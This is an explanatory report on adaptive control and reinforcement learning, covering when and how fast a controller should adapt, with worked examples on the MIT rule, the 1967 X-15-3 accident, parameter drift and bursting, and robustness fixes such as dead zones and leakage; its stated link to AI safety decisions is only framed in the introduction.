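# When and how to adapt a controller: criteria from adaptive control and reinforcement learning, and their use in AI safety responses

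## What it means to adapt a controller

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that studies controllers that change their own settings while they run. An ordinary controller turns measurements into actions by a rule that its designer fixes before the machine starts. An adaptive controller revises that rule while the machine runs, because the machine has worn, the load has changed, or the designer never knew the machine well enough. The field grew largely out of autopilot design for high-performance aircraft in the 1950s. Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence with roots in the study of animal learning, addresses much the same problem with programs that improve their behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

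Researchers in adaptive control and reinforcement learning have had to decide when a controller should change, how fast, how far and on what evidence. Companies that develop AI systems now face similar decisions when they tighten the filters and monitors around a model, retrain it, return to an earlier version or pause its release. How far the researchers' criteria apply to those decisions depends on what the criteria assume, so this report explains the engineering first.

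### The feedback loop and the loop around it

A thermostat controls an electric heater in a room. Control engineers call the room the plant and the thermostat the controller; reinforcement-learning researchers call them the environment and the policy. Suppose it is 0 °C outside and the room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. The target is 20 °C, and the thermostat sets the heat output to k(20 − y) watts, where y is the room temperature and k, the gain, is 900. The temperature settles when heat in equals heat out, so 900(20 − y) = 100y, which gives y = 18 °C.

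Now someone leaves a window ajar and the loss doubles to 200 watts per degree. If the heater stayed at its old output of 1,800 watts, the room would fall to 9 °C. With the thermostat working, 900(20 − y) = 200y, and the room settles at 16.4 °C. The heat output has risen to nearly 3,300 watts through ordinary feedback, with the same formula and the same k. Adaptation would change k itself. A slower, outer loop could divide the heat output by the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, calculate that the loss is now 200 watts per degree, and raise k to 1,800, which brings the room back to 18 °C.

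A controller can change k without adapting. The thermostat could store one gain for a closed window and another for an open one, with a switch on the window frame to select between them. Engineers call this gain scheduling. In *Concepts, Methods and Techniques in Adaptive Control*, Dumont and Huzmezan cite the control theorist George Zames, who said that a non-adaptive controller uses only information the designer had beforehand, while an adaptive one also uses information that arrives during operation. They adopt a narrower definition, which requires the controller to have a mechanism for adjusting its own parameters using that information. A schedule is enough when the plant changes predictably with operating conditions, and they note that gain scheduling eventually solved the flight-control problem for which engineers had invented adaptive control.

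The line between feedback and adaptation is partly a convention, since the thermostat and its outer loop together form a more complicated feedback system. In practice, they differ in speed. The thermostat responds to temperature, which changes within the hour, while the outer loop responds to the room's heat loss, which should rarely change. Auto-tuning falls in between, and *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 1987) covers it alongside continuous adaptation. An auto-tuning controller enters a special tuning mode when an operator asks for it or an automatic diagnosis calls for it. It then runs a short experiment on the plant, computes new settings and keeps them fixed.

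The heated room may not need an adaptive controller. A fixed gain of 9,000 would hold it at 19.8 °C with the window shut and 19.6 °C with it ajar, and Dumont and Huzmezan advise adapting only if no fixed controller can reach a satisfactory compromise between performance and robust stability. But if the heater takes half an hour to warm up, a high gain makes the temperature swing because the controller's strong corrections arrive late. Åström shows that a high fixed gain is safe only at frequencies where the designer's uncertainty about the plant's phase, roughly the timing of its response, stays below a quarter of a cycle.

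His simplest example of a plant that no constant gain can control is one that integrates its input with unknown sign. An unmarked shower lever behaves this way if y, the deviation from the desired temperature, changes at the rate b·u when the lever is at position u, with b either +1 or −1. The controller u = −k·y makes y change at the rate −bk·y, so the deviation dies away only if b and k have the same sign. Whichever sign the designer picks for k, the error grows without limit for one of the two values of b. Only the temperature's response to the lever can reveal which value is correct. Åström adds that the standard assumptions behind the stability proofs for one large family of adaptive schemes are so strong that a fixed high-gain controller could have done the job as well.

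### Identifier and design step

The usual adaptive controller automates what an engineer would do by hand, which is to model the plant and then design a controller for the model. At each sampling instant the outer loop takes these steps:

1. It records the latest action and the latest measurement.
2. An identifier compares the measurement with what its current model of the plant predicted.
3. The identifier corrects the model by the rule: new estimate = old estimate + K × (measured value − predicted value).
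4. A design step computes the controller settings that would suit the plant if the new estimate were exactly right.
5. The inner loop runs with those settings until the next sample.

Suppose the identifier in the room example still uses the old loss of 100 watts per degree. At 16.4 °C, it would predict a heat output of 1,636 watts, but the heater delivers 3,273. With K at 0.01, the estimate rises to 116, then to 130 if the same measurement is repeated, and further repeats would bring it closer to 200. Practical identifiers mostly compute K from the data by least squares. The design step then sets k = 9 × estimated loss, the gain that balances the room at 18 °C.

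Step 4, the design step, uses the estimate as though it were the truth, an assumption that engineers call certainty equivalence. According to Åström (1989), in *Adaptive Control*, practically all the adaptive algorithms then in use rested on it. Dumont and Huzmezan call the term something of a euphemism for ignoring the uncertainty. In the room example, if the afternoon sun adds 1,000 watts that the identifier's model has no term for, the heater works less, the identifier settles on a loss of 142 watts per degree instead of 200, and the design step sets k to about 1,280. After sunset the room drops to 17.3 °C. That error is small, but step 4 took no account of the doubt about the 142 figure and would have used a wildly wrong estimate in the same way.

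Some schemes adjust the controller settings directly, without first modelling the plant. In model-reference adaptive control, the designer specifies a reference model that responds as the plant ideally would, and the outer loop adjusts the gains to shrink the gap between the plant's response and the model's. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, demonstrate this on a simulated system that can stand for a robot joint, whose damping coefficient falls abruptly from 10 to 0.1 halfway through the run. Their reference model has a total damping term of 20 in the equation of motion. Before the change, the joint supplies all 20 and the controller's damping gain should be zero; afterwards, the joint supplies 0.2 and the controller must add 19.8. Although the controller is not told of the change, its gains shift rapidly and the joint keeps following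 its reference. The method is designed to keep tracking error small and signals bounded, and the gains need not converge to their ideal values. Dumont and Huzmezan see a drawback in direct schemes, which is that they give engineers no explicit plant model whose quality can be checked.

### Steering and finding out

A certainty-equivalent controller learns from whatever data its steering happens to produce, but it doesn't choose actions in order to learn. In *Dual control theory. I* (1960), the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced the idea that an action serves two purposes, learning about the plant and steering it. His *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964) described a controller that mixes trial actions, which test the plant, with directive actions, which bring it to the required state.

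The two jobs conflict, as a small calculation shows. Let the deviation from target follow

y(next) = y + b·u + noise,

where y is now 10 and the controller's estimate of b is 1, with a variance of 1. Certainty equivalence sets u = −10, which would cancel the deviation if b were exactly 1. But b may well be 0 or 2. The expected squared deviation after the move, leaving aside the noise, is (10 + u)² + u², and at u = −10 it comes to 100, no better than doing nothing. The best single move is u = −5, which gives 50. So doubt about the plant calls for caution. Yet the smaller action also reveals less. If the noise has a variance of 25 and all the errors are Gaussian, the cautious move cuts the variance of the estimate of b from 1 to 0.5, and the bold one cuts it to 0.2. A controller with many steps ahead of it might do well to accept a worse result now for the sake of the better estimate. And a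 certainty-equivalent controller that has reached its target, with y at zero, applies no action at all and learns nothing further about b.

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, call the right mixture of probing and caution "the grand goal" of adaptive control, and equate it with balancing exploration and exploitation in machine learning. In principle, a controller can find this mixture by the method Richard Bellman proposed, which treats uncertainty about the plant as part of the state and optimises over both together, so that the value of information is automatically taken into account. However, Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, note that the optimal adaptive agent is generally intractable to compute, even for toy problems. Designers of practical controllers therefore use approximations,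 add test signals, or hope that normal operation provides enough excitation, meaning variation rich enough to reveal the unknown parameters.

### The same problem with a reward

Bellman's approach also leads to reinforcement learning. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, trace modern methods to the approximations that researchers devised because his exact calculation was too large. The vocabulary is as follows. At each step an agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. A policy is the rule from states to actions, which is to say a controller. The agent seeks the policy with the largest expected sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay. Regret measures the price of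 learning:

regret after T steps = total reward of the best policy over T steps − total reward actually received.

Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) explained the new subject of reinforcement learning to control engineers in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, and the three adjectives in the title describe the method. "Optimal" distinguishes it from tracking, in which the controller follows a specified path. The designer of a walking robot may be unable to write down the path that each limb should follow, but can still ask for forward movement without falling over. "Adaptive" means that the agent starts without an accurate model of the plant. "Direct" means that it never builds one. This was the method's main appeal, because in nonlinear optimal control, repeating the design step of an identify-then-design scheme at every sample takes a great deal of computation.

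Their main example is Q-learning. The agent keeps a number Q(x, a) for each state x and action a, an estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking a in x and acting optimally afterwards. When the action yields reward r and leads to state x′, the agent makes the correction

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β[r + γ · max Q(x′, ·) − Q(x, a)].

Suppose that Q(x, a) is 10, the reward is 2, the best value in the next state is 12, γ is 0.9 and β is 0.1. The value calculated from this experience is 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, to 10.28. This update has the same form as the identifier's correction in the heated room, but it corrects a forecast of reward instead of a forecast of heat. Sutton and colleagues report that the estimates converge to the true values with probability one, given a suitable schedule for β, provided that the agent keeps trying all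 actions in all states. The theorem therefore requires the kind of probing Feldbaum described. They call this condition weak because any algorithm able to solve the problem would have to meet it, but it is a demanding condition for somebody running a chemical plant.

Control engineers work on physical plants, and Vernade and colleagues report that a contribution to their research typically needs a formal certificate, meaning a proof that the closed loop remains stable. Reinforcement-learning researchers have traditionally worked in simulators, where an agent can fail repeatedly without doing damage, and they judge methods mostly by performance on benchmarks. The assumptions in their proofs reflect this difference. The basic proof for model-reference control assumes that some setting of the gains reproduces the reference model exactly, while the convergence proof for Q-learning assumes finitely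 many states and unlimited trials.

The guarantees also differ in kind. Classical adaptive control mostly guarantees good behaviour in the limit of endless data. Matni and colleagues recommend the newer finite-data results, which bound the loss at any given time. One of these results partly restores the case for certainty equivalence. It shows that, for linear plants with a quadratic cost, the regret of certainty equivalence grows as √T with high probability, provided the initial estimates are already accurate enough. At that rate, running four times as long only doubles the regret.

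By Zames's test, a policy that its developers train in a simulator and then freeze is not adaptive in service, even if it learned a great deal in training. It adapts again when a person or an outer loop changes it based on what has happened since it was frozen.

### The parts of an adaptation rule

Neither field has a standard term for the whole procedure by which a controller changes, so this report uses the working term "adaptation rule". An adaptation rule specifies what to watch, what value triggers a change, what guarantee that trigger provides, how far the change goes, and what conditions must hold before the change is adopted or reversed. The table shows a possible rule for the heated room alongside Q-learning.

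| Part | Heated room | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to watch | Heat output per degree of indoor–outdoor difference, averaged over each night, when the sun cannot distort it | The reward and the next state |
| Trigger | Two nights running more than 40 watts per degree above the value behind the current gain, or two nights running more than 40 below it | Every step |
| Guarantee | A false alarm on about one pair of nights in 1,000 | Convergence to the true values, if the agent keeps trying every action in every state |
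| Size of the change | Half the distance to the newly computed gain | A fraction β of the gap |
| Test | Over the next three nights the room must sit nearer 18 °C, without swings of more than a degree; otherwise the old gain returns | None |

The figure of one in 1,000 is calculated assuming that errors in the nightly averages are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 20 watts per degree. If windy nights cluster, false alarms will be more frequent. With the window ajar, the rule would raise k from 900 to 1,350 and the room would warm from 16.4 to 17.4 °C, which passes the test. The last entry in the Q-learning column reflects the fact that the basic algorithm applies every correction without first comparing the new policy with the old one.

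An ad hoc response is a change whose trigger, size or test nobody had settled before the event that prompted it. The occupant who feels cold one evening and doubles the gain is responding ad hoc. This may be the right thing to do, and it may draw on facts that no rule covered, such as a smell of burning from the heater. But nobody can say how often a person acting this way would be reacting to a single windy night, and nothing specifies what would justify turning the gain back down.

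A rule written down beforehand can still be a bad one. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount how the MIT rule, an early scheme for autopilots, specified every adjustment exactly and could still make a system unstable. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, reviews several such cases and concludes that some practitioners' distrust of adaptive control was warranted, because its deficiencies were not immediately apparent and normally showed up as unexpected instabilities. Using a rule also still requires judgment. Åström observed in 1989 that most adaptive controllers on the market had more than three parameters that the user had to choose, which required a reasonable knowledge of the plant.

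## How fast a controller may adapt

An engineer has to choose how fast an adaptive controller adapts. The identifier should revise its estimate of the plant more slowly than the closed loop settles after a disturbance, but faster than the plant itself changes.

Adaptation should be slower than the loop, as the heated room shows. Suppose the room is still warming by a degree an hour, and its walls and furniture absorb 500 watt-hours for each degree. Then 500 watts of the heater's output is warming the walls and furniture, and an identifier that took its reading now would count it as heat lost. With the room 18 °C warmer than the outside air, it would overestimate the heat loss by 28 watts per degree, and the design step would raise the gain unnecessarily. Fast adaptation also undermines the stability analysis, because a proof that the loop is stable at every fixed gain doesn't show that it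 is stable when the gain changes while the loop is still responding to the previous value.

An identifier can also be too slow. Suppose, as before, that each nightly average of the heat loss has a standard deviation of 20 watts per degree, and that damp is getting into the insulation and raising the loss by 1 watt per degree every night. Averaging the last n nights cuts the noise variance to 400/n, but the estimate lags (n − 1)/2 watts per degree below the true value. The expected squared error, 400/n + (n − 1)²/4, is smallest at n = 10, where the typical error is about 8 watts per degree. If the loss rises by 10 watts per degree every night, the best average covers only two nights, and the typical error is 15 watts per degree.

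A sudden failure is harder to adapt to. When an aircraft loses part of a control surface, the plant changes faster than the loop can settle, so no identifier can be both slower than the loop and faster than the change. The old controller then has to keep the plant within safe bounds until the estimate is accurate again. The simulated robot joint that abruptly lost 99 per cent of its damping handled this well, but it still had a little damping left. If a failure makes the deviation double every two seconds and identification takes ten seconds, the deviation grows 32-fold before the controller has the right settings.

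### The MIT rule

The MIT rule, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised for autopilots in the late 1950s, shows how an adaptive controller can speed up without anyone having touched its settings. In the simplest case, engineers know how the plant responds over time but don't know its gain, kp, except that it is positive. The controller multiplies the command r by an adjustable number θ. The plant has the transfer function kp/(s² + as + b), which is shorthand for a differential equation, and the reference model has the same form with a known gain km:

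plant: y″ + a·y′ + b·y = kp·θ·r

model: ym″ + a·ym′ + b·ym = km·r

The two outputs agree when θ = km/kp. Since nobody knows kp, the rule moves θ in whichever direction reduces the squared error. With e = y − ym, gradient descent on e²/2 gives

dθ/dt = −γ · e · ∂e/∂θ.

If θ changes slowly, ∂e/∂θ is the plant's response to the command alone, which equals (kp/km)·ym. The unknown factor kp/km is a positive constant, so the designer can absorb it into the adaptation gain g:

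dθ/dt = −g · e · ym.

The rule lowers θ when the plant's output is above a positive model output and raises θ when it is below. But the derivation treated θ as fixed to find the slope, and the rule then changes θ.

To see the consequence, hold the command at a constant R and wait until the model settles at ym = km·R/b. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives e″ + a·e′ + b·e = R(kp·θ − km). Differentiating once more and substituting the rule for dθ/dt gives

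e‴ + a·e″ + b·e′ + g·kp·R·ym·e = 0.

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test, an equation of this form with positive coefficients is stable only if a·b exceeds the last coefficient. When b is 1, ym is simply km·R, and the loop is unstable if

g·km·kp·R² > ab.

(For other values of b, the limit on the right is ab².)

Let a = b = 1 and g·km·kp = 0.5. With R = 1, the left side is 0.5, and the error oscillates but shrinks to about 28 per cent of its size with each swing. Doubling the command to R = 2, with the same plant, model and adaptation gain, raises the left side to 2, and each swing is then about two and a half times as large as the one before. For small g, the rule corrects θ at a rate proportional to g·R², so doubling the command makes adaptation four times as fast, which is too fast for the loop to remain stable. Anderson calls the rule's failure unpredictable, and an engineer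 who had tested this controller only at R = 1 would have had no warning of it.

A common remedy is to divide the correction by 1 + ym². In this example, with km = 1, the left side of the condition becomes 0.5·R²/(1 + R²), which stays below 0.5 no matter how large the constant command R is.

### When slower adaptation does not help

The MIT rule can also fail at any adaptation speed if the plant and the model respond differently to fast signals. Most models leave out some small delays, such as the time an actuator takes to move. These unmodelled dynamics hardly matter for slow commands, but they can make the plant respond to fast ones in the opposite direction from the model.

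Engineers analyse this case with averaging theory. If g is small enough, θ barely moves during one cycle of the command, so the analyst can replace the product e·ym with its average over the cycle. For a sinusoidal command, let M be the amplitude of the model's output, P the amplitude that the plant's output would have at θ = 1, and φ the phase difference between them. The averaged rule is

dθ/dt ≈ −(g/2)(P·M·cos φ · θ − M²).

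θ settles when φ is below 90 degrees, because cos φ is positive, and grows exponentially when φ is above 90 degrees, because cos φ is negative. A smaller g slows the growth but can't stop it, because the corrections are in the wrong direction on average.

In one example, the model has a single lag of one second, and the plant has the same lag plus two more of a tenth of a second each. At a command frequency of 2 radians per second, their outputs differ in phase by 23 degrees, and the rule works. At 20 radians per second they differ by 127 degrees, and it fails. If the command contains both frequencies, their effects add up. The model and plant both respond so weakly at the higher frequency that the higher-frequency component would have to be about 24 times as large as the lower-frequency one to make θ run away. So the rule's safety depends on the commands as well as the plant. Rohrs' counterexample,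 which Anderson describes as an attempt "to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms", also relies on unmodelled dynamics.

The conclusions of averaging hold only when adaptation is slow enough. In the earlier example with R = 2, the plant and model have identical dynamics, so the system passes the averaged test, but it is still unstable.

### The X-15's gain changer

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. It could climb from dense air to near-vacuum and return in a few minutes. A tail surface that turns an aircraft sharply at low altitude has almost no effect in such thin air, so the right controller gain varied enormously within one flight. Two of the three aircraft had fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third, the X-15-3, carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Minneapolis-Honeywell.

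The MH-96 had no identifier. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised its gain until the control loop began to oscillate, then held it there. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) describes the system as working "at the cusp of dynamic instability". A filter isolated the part of the control signal near the expected frequency of oscillation. If the amplitude of the filtered signal exceeded a preset threshold, the gain changer lowered the gain, and otherwise it raised it. Designers therefore didn't need accurate aerodynamic data or measurements of the surrounding air.

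The adaptive controller mostly worked as intended over 65 flights. NASA found that the aircraft responded almost uniformly to the pilot across nearly all aerodynamic conditions, and that the controller helped most during re-entry. But its advantage over fixed gains was modest. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh report that pilots rated the two systems similarly except in thin air, and that the fixed-gain aircraft handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6.

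The method used the filtered oscillation to judge the gain, but the oscillation was often an unreliable sign. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements all contained some of the same frequency and pushed the gain below its proper value. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the oscillation, so the gain kept rising. Slack in the mechanical linkage caused a delay during re-entry. The control surfaces regained their effect quickly, but the loop did not close until a disturbance was big enough to take up the slack, so the gain stayed at its maximum for too long. According to NASA, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights after a pitch command had saturated the system.

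### The accident of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 towards a planned altitude of 250,000 feet. According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, the trouble began one minute after launch, when the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod started arcing. The arcing sent noise through the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

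Thompson and Welsh published the record of the pitch gain from that flight. The noise repeatedly drove the gains down. This would have mattered little in dense air, but at high altitude the MH-96 also used its average gain to arm and disarm the small rockets that steered the aircraft, arming them at 90 per cent and disarming them at 60 per cent. Adams was therefore without these automatic rockets for most of the flight above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed that they were off. He switched to manual rocket control, apparently misread his display, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. At about 240,000 feet it went into a spin.

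During the spin, Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signal that would normally have lowered the gains, which rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and fell into thickening air, where the pitch gain needed to come down quickly. But the pitch loop went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that swung the tail surfaces through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, and the gain changer could not reduce the gain. Since the same surfaces controlled roll, Adams lost effective control of both axes. In Barshi and colleagues' timeline, the aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the limit cycle started, and Adams was killed.

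The MH-96 had stopped adapting just as the plant was changing fastest. A large command can therefore disrupt adaptation in opposite ways. It makes the MIT rule adapt too fast, but it kept the MH-96 from lowering its gain at all.

### How much of the accident was the controller's fault

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* reconstructs the MH-96 controller and tests it in a detailed simulation of the aircraft. The simulation represents the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of control effectiveness on the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The heading drifted to about 15 degrees, the aircraft left its planned path near peak altitude, and it fell into a spinning dive from which the controller never recovered. The gains went into a limit cycle, as they had in 1967. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky conclude that the failure took the aircraft too far from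 the dynamics assumed in the design for adjusting the gains to compensate.

The 80 per cent loss is an assumption, though. They pieced together the sequence of events largely from radio transcripts, and their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking early in the flight or Adams's recovery from the spin. The flight record that Thompson and Welsh published suggests a different sequence, in which noise lowered the gains and the rockets cut out. The simulation is good evidence that the MH-96 could have been unable to cope with a sudden failure of this size, but much weaker evidence that such a failure occurred.

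NASA reviewed the accident again in 2014, partly because it was still the only aerospace flight accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014, *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*). *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) examines the electrical power, flight control and instruments together, and how their failures affected the pilot's decisions.

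Barshi and colleagues emphasize causes outside the controller. Managers had not required environmental testing of the experiment that arced. Ground controllers saw erratic data and acknowledged the pilot's report of warning lights, but kept telling him he was in good shape. His main attitude display had two modes, and he seems to have mistaken one for the other. He was also extremely busy, and apparently forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he took manual control. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. But they also attribute the destruction of the aircraft to the limit cycle that the MH-96 induced, and list its known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. Thompson and Welsh likewise did not blame the adaptive feature alone, but they did not absolve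 it either, because it was supposed to work despite such practical complications.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a replacement that combines a schedule of fixed gains with an adaptive correction meant to restore the behaviour of a reference model. When a control surface reaches the limit of its travel, the controller calculates how much of the tracking error is due to that limit and adapts only to the rest. In the simulation with the 80 per cent loss, the new controller recovered and completed the manoeuvre. Dydek and colleagues even say that all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with a modern controller.

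That claim rests on simulations of a failure that the researchers chose. The guarantee also covers only limits on how far a control surface can move, not how fast. The longer account, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), calls the design "magnitude-saturation-accommodating". In the last seconds of the real flight, the tail surfaces were moving as fast as they could. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2019) later presented an adaptive controller that allows for both limits by adding a filter to the control path and modifying the adaptation.

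## When the data are good enough to learn from

A controller that adapts at a sensible speed can still fail if its data contain too little information about the plant. The characteristic failure is bursting, in which the controller works well for days, starts to oscillate widely for no apparent reason, and then recovers without help.

### How a quiet loop loses its model

Anderson explains bursting with a first-order plant,

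y′ + c·y = b·u,

in which b and c are both 1, though the controller has to estimate them. Without control, a deviation in y dies away as e^(−t). The designer wants a bandwidth d of 2, so that it dies away as e^(−2t), and the feedback u = −k·y achieves this if k = (d − c)/b. With the correct estimates, k is 1 and the closed-loop pole is at −2. (A pole at λ means that deviations change as e^(λt), so a positive pole means growth.)

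Suppose the command stays constant for a long time. Once y and u have settled, y′ is zero and the plant's equation reduces to c·y = b·u, so the data determine only the ratio of the two estimates. Estimates of 3 and 3, or of −0.5 and −0.5, fit as well as 1 and 1, and measurement noise can move the pair anywhere along the line where they are equal. If both drift to −0.5, the design step computes k = (2 + 0.5)/(−0.5) = −5. This moves the pole from −2 to +4, and deviations grow more than 50-fold every second.

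Trouble usually starts before the estimates change sign. When both equal p, the design step sets k = 2/p − 1, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. If the actuator has two unmodelled lags of 0.1 seconds each, the loop begins to oscillate once k passes 24, when p is about 0.08. Hovd and Bitmead describe the general pattern in *Directional Leakage and Parameter Drift*. The drift does no harm until the estimates approach values at which the modelled plant would be uncontrollable (here, b = 0), and the controller then makes violent moves. Those moves produce the informative data that the identifier lacked, so the estimates return to reasonable values. The loop then settles, and the drift begins again.

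Bursts can also occur without noise. In *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, Åström simulates a plant with a constant offset that the model omits. The output can rest exactly on target while the estimate is wrong by the ratio of the offset to the target. With the estimator constants from one of his examples, this resting point becomes unstable when the offset exceeds about 95 per cent of the target. The output then leaves the target in repeated bursts, but the dynamics that the model captures dominate farther away and pull the system back.

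### Persistent excitation

Engineers call the missing property persistent excitation. Let w be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, which in Anderson's plant is (u, −y). The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that

∫ (v·w(s))² ds ≥ α, integrating from t to t + T,

for every starting time t and every direction v of length 1. In words, every window of length T must contain enough variation to expose an error in any combination of the parameters. The constant command fails this test. Raising both estimates by the same amount corresponds to a direction in which v·w is proportional to u − y, and u − y is zero throughout. If u is a sine wave with a frequency of 1 radian per second, y lags behind it by an eighth of a cycle, (u − y)² averages a quarter of the squared amplitude, and the identifier can separate b from c.

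Each sinusoid in the input lets the identifier determine two parameters, and a constant lets it determine one more. Hovd and Bitmead simulated a plant with five unknown parameters under a command with two sinusoids, enough to determine only four. The output tracked the command well for nearly two million samples while the parameter estimates drifted.

The size of α matters too. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proves that arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts in a wide class of algorithms, and his proof shows how to produce them. Suppose a measurement equals w·θ plus a disturbance of at most 0.01, and θ is 1. While w is 0.0025, a disturbance of 0.01 produces a reading of 0.0125, which is what θ = 5 would give without any disturbance, so the identifier settles on 5. When w later rises to 1, the prediction is wrong by about 4. A disturbance a tenth as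 large can cause the same error if w is also a tenth as large during the initial period. The signal in this example satisfies the integral condition for a tiny α, so the condition protects a controller only if the excitation is large compared with the disturbances.

An engineer can't guarantee excitation of w through the command alone, because w includes the plant's output, which depends on what the adaptive loop does. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*, by Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, points out that persistent excitation of w makes the errors decay exponentially from any starting point. Researchers have often wrongly concluded that exciting the command has the same effect.

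Engineers can stop the adaptation when the signals vary too little, or add a probing signal to keep them varying. Probing is the deliberate experiment Feldbaum had in mind, and it disturbs the process. A smaller probe disturbs it less, but the rate at which information accumulates is proportional to the square of the probe's amplitude, so a probe a tenth as large needs a hundred times as long to reach the same accuracy.

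Stopping avoids disturbing the process, but the model can become outdated. In Anderson's plant, b and c could both fall from 1 to 0.2 while the signals were constant, and every prediction would stay exact. With k still at 1, the pole would then be at −0.4, and the next deviation would take five times as long to die away as the designer intended. Tsakalis shows that the error in such cases can be as large as the range of possible parameters allows, however slowly the plant changes.

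### Rohrs' counterexample

At the end of the 1970s, theorists proved that several adaptive schemes were stable, provided the designer knew the structure of the plant, including roughly how many lags it had. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when the designer lacks that knowledge. Their model included the plant's one slow lag but left out its faster dynamics, which had a time constant of about a fifteenth of a second. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the command and one on the output.

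They first applied a command made up of a small constant and a large sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the initial closed loop lagged by half a cycle. The gains and the output grew until the loop went unstable. A slightly larger sine wave at 8 radians per second did not destabilize the loop. They then held the command constant and added a sinusoidal disturbance of 8 radians per second to the output. The output appeared to settle, but one of the gains kept drifting until the loop became unstable. Even a constant disturbance had this effect. They concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs".

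The drift is easy to follow in a simple case of the plant that Sanei and French (2004), in *Towards a performance theory of robust adaptive control*, use to compare adaptation rules:

plant: x′ = θ·x + u + disturbance

controller: u = −x − q·x

adaptation rule: q′ = x²

Here x is the deviation from target and q is the controller's estimate of θ. Let θ be 2, let q start at the correct value of 2, and let the disturbance be a constant 0.05. The deviation settles at 0.05/(q − 1). The rate of change of q is proportional to x², which is never negative, so q can only rise, and the deviation shrinks as q rises. After nearly two days q is close to 12, the deviation has fallen from 0.05 to less than 0.005, and the controller appears to be working better than ever. But if the actuator has the same two unmodelled lags of a tenth of a second, the loop becomes unstable when q passes 11.8. If the disturbance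 is doubled, this happens in a quarter of the time, after about 12 hours. Rohrs and colleagues found the same inverse-square relation in their simulations. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) reports the effect in a more complicated system, where the estimates grow without bound under a persistent disturbance although the output remains well controlled.

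Other control theorists replied that both of Rohrs' instabilities had known causes. In the test at 16.1 radians per second, nearly all of the command was at a frequency where the plant behaved very differently from the model, so the corrections reinforced the error, as they can under the MIT rule. In the tests with a constant command, the controller adjusted two parameters but the data could determine only one, so both could drift. This diagnosis is right, but the practical problem remains. An operator can avoid unsuitable commands but cannot choose the disturbances, and many plants run at a constant set point most of the time.

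### Dead zone, leakage and projection

Engineers therefore modified the adaptation rules to keep them safe when the data are poor. A dead zone stops the updates whenever the error is small enough for a disturbance to explain it. In the example, a dead zone of ±0.05 holds q at 2, so the drift never starts. The designer must know how large the disturbances can be, and the controller cannot improve while the error is inside the zone. If a cautious designer allowed for disturbances of 0.5, the deviation would be guaranteed only to end up below 0.5, ten times what the well-set controller leaves. It might not shrink to zero even if the disturbance disappears. Tsakalis adds that a dead zone gives no guarantee about peak errors when the plant itself is drifting.

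Leakage pulls the estimate towards a reference value that the designer chose beforehand. With a reference of zero, the rule in the example might become q′ = x² − 0.01·q. The estimate can no longer climb for ever, because the pull grows with it. But the pull also acts when nothing is wrong. With no disturbance, and with q starting at 2 and the deviation at 0.01, the deviation dies away while q leaks towards zero. After 69 seconds q drops below 1 and the loop becomes unstable, though the deviation is by then far too small to notice. About a minute and a half later the deviation bursts to roughly 0.6. The burst pushes q back up, and smaller bursts follow until the deviation settles at 0.1.

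That final deviation is √(0.01·(θ − 1)), so the designer cannot calculate it without knowing θ. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) identifies this as a general weakness of leakage, along with poor transient behaviour, and adds that the estimate produced with leakage no longer reliably indicates the true parameter.

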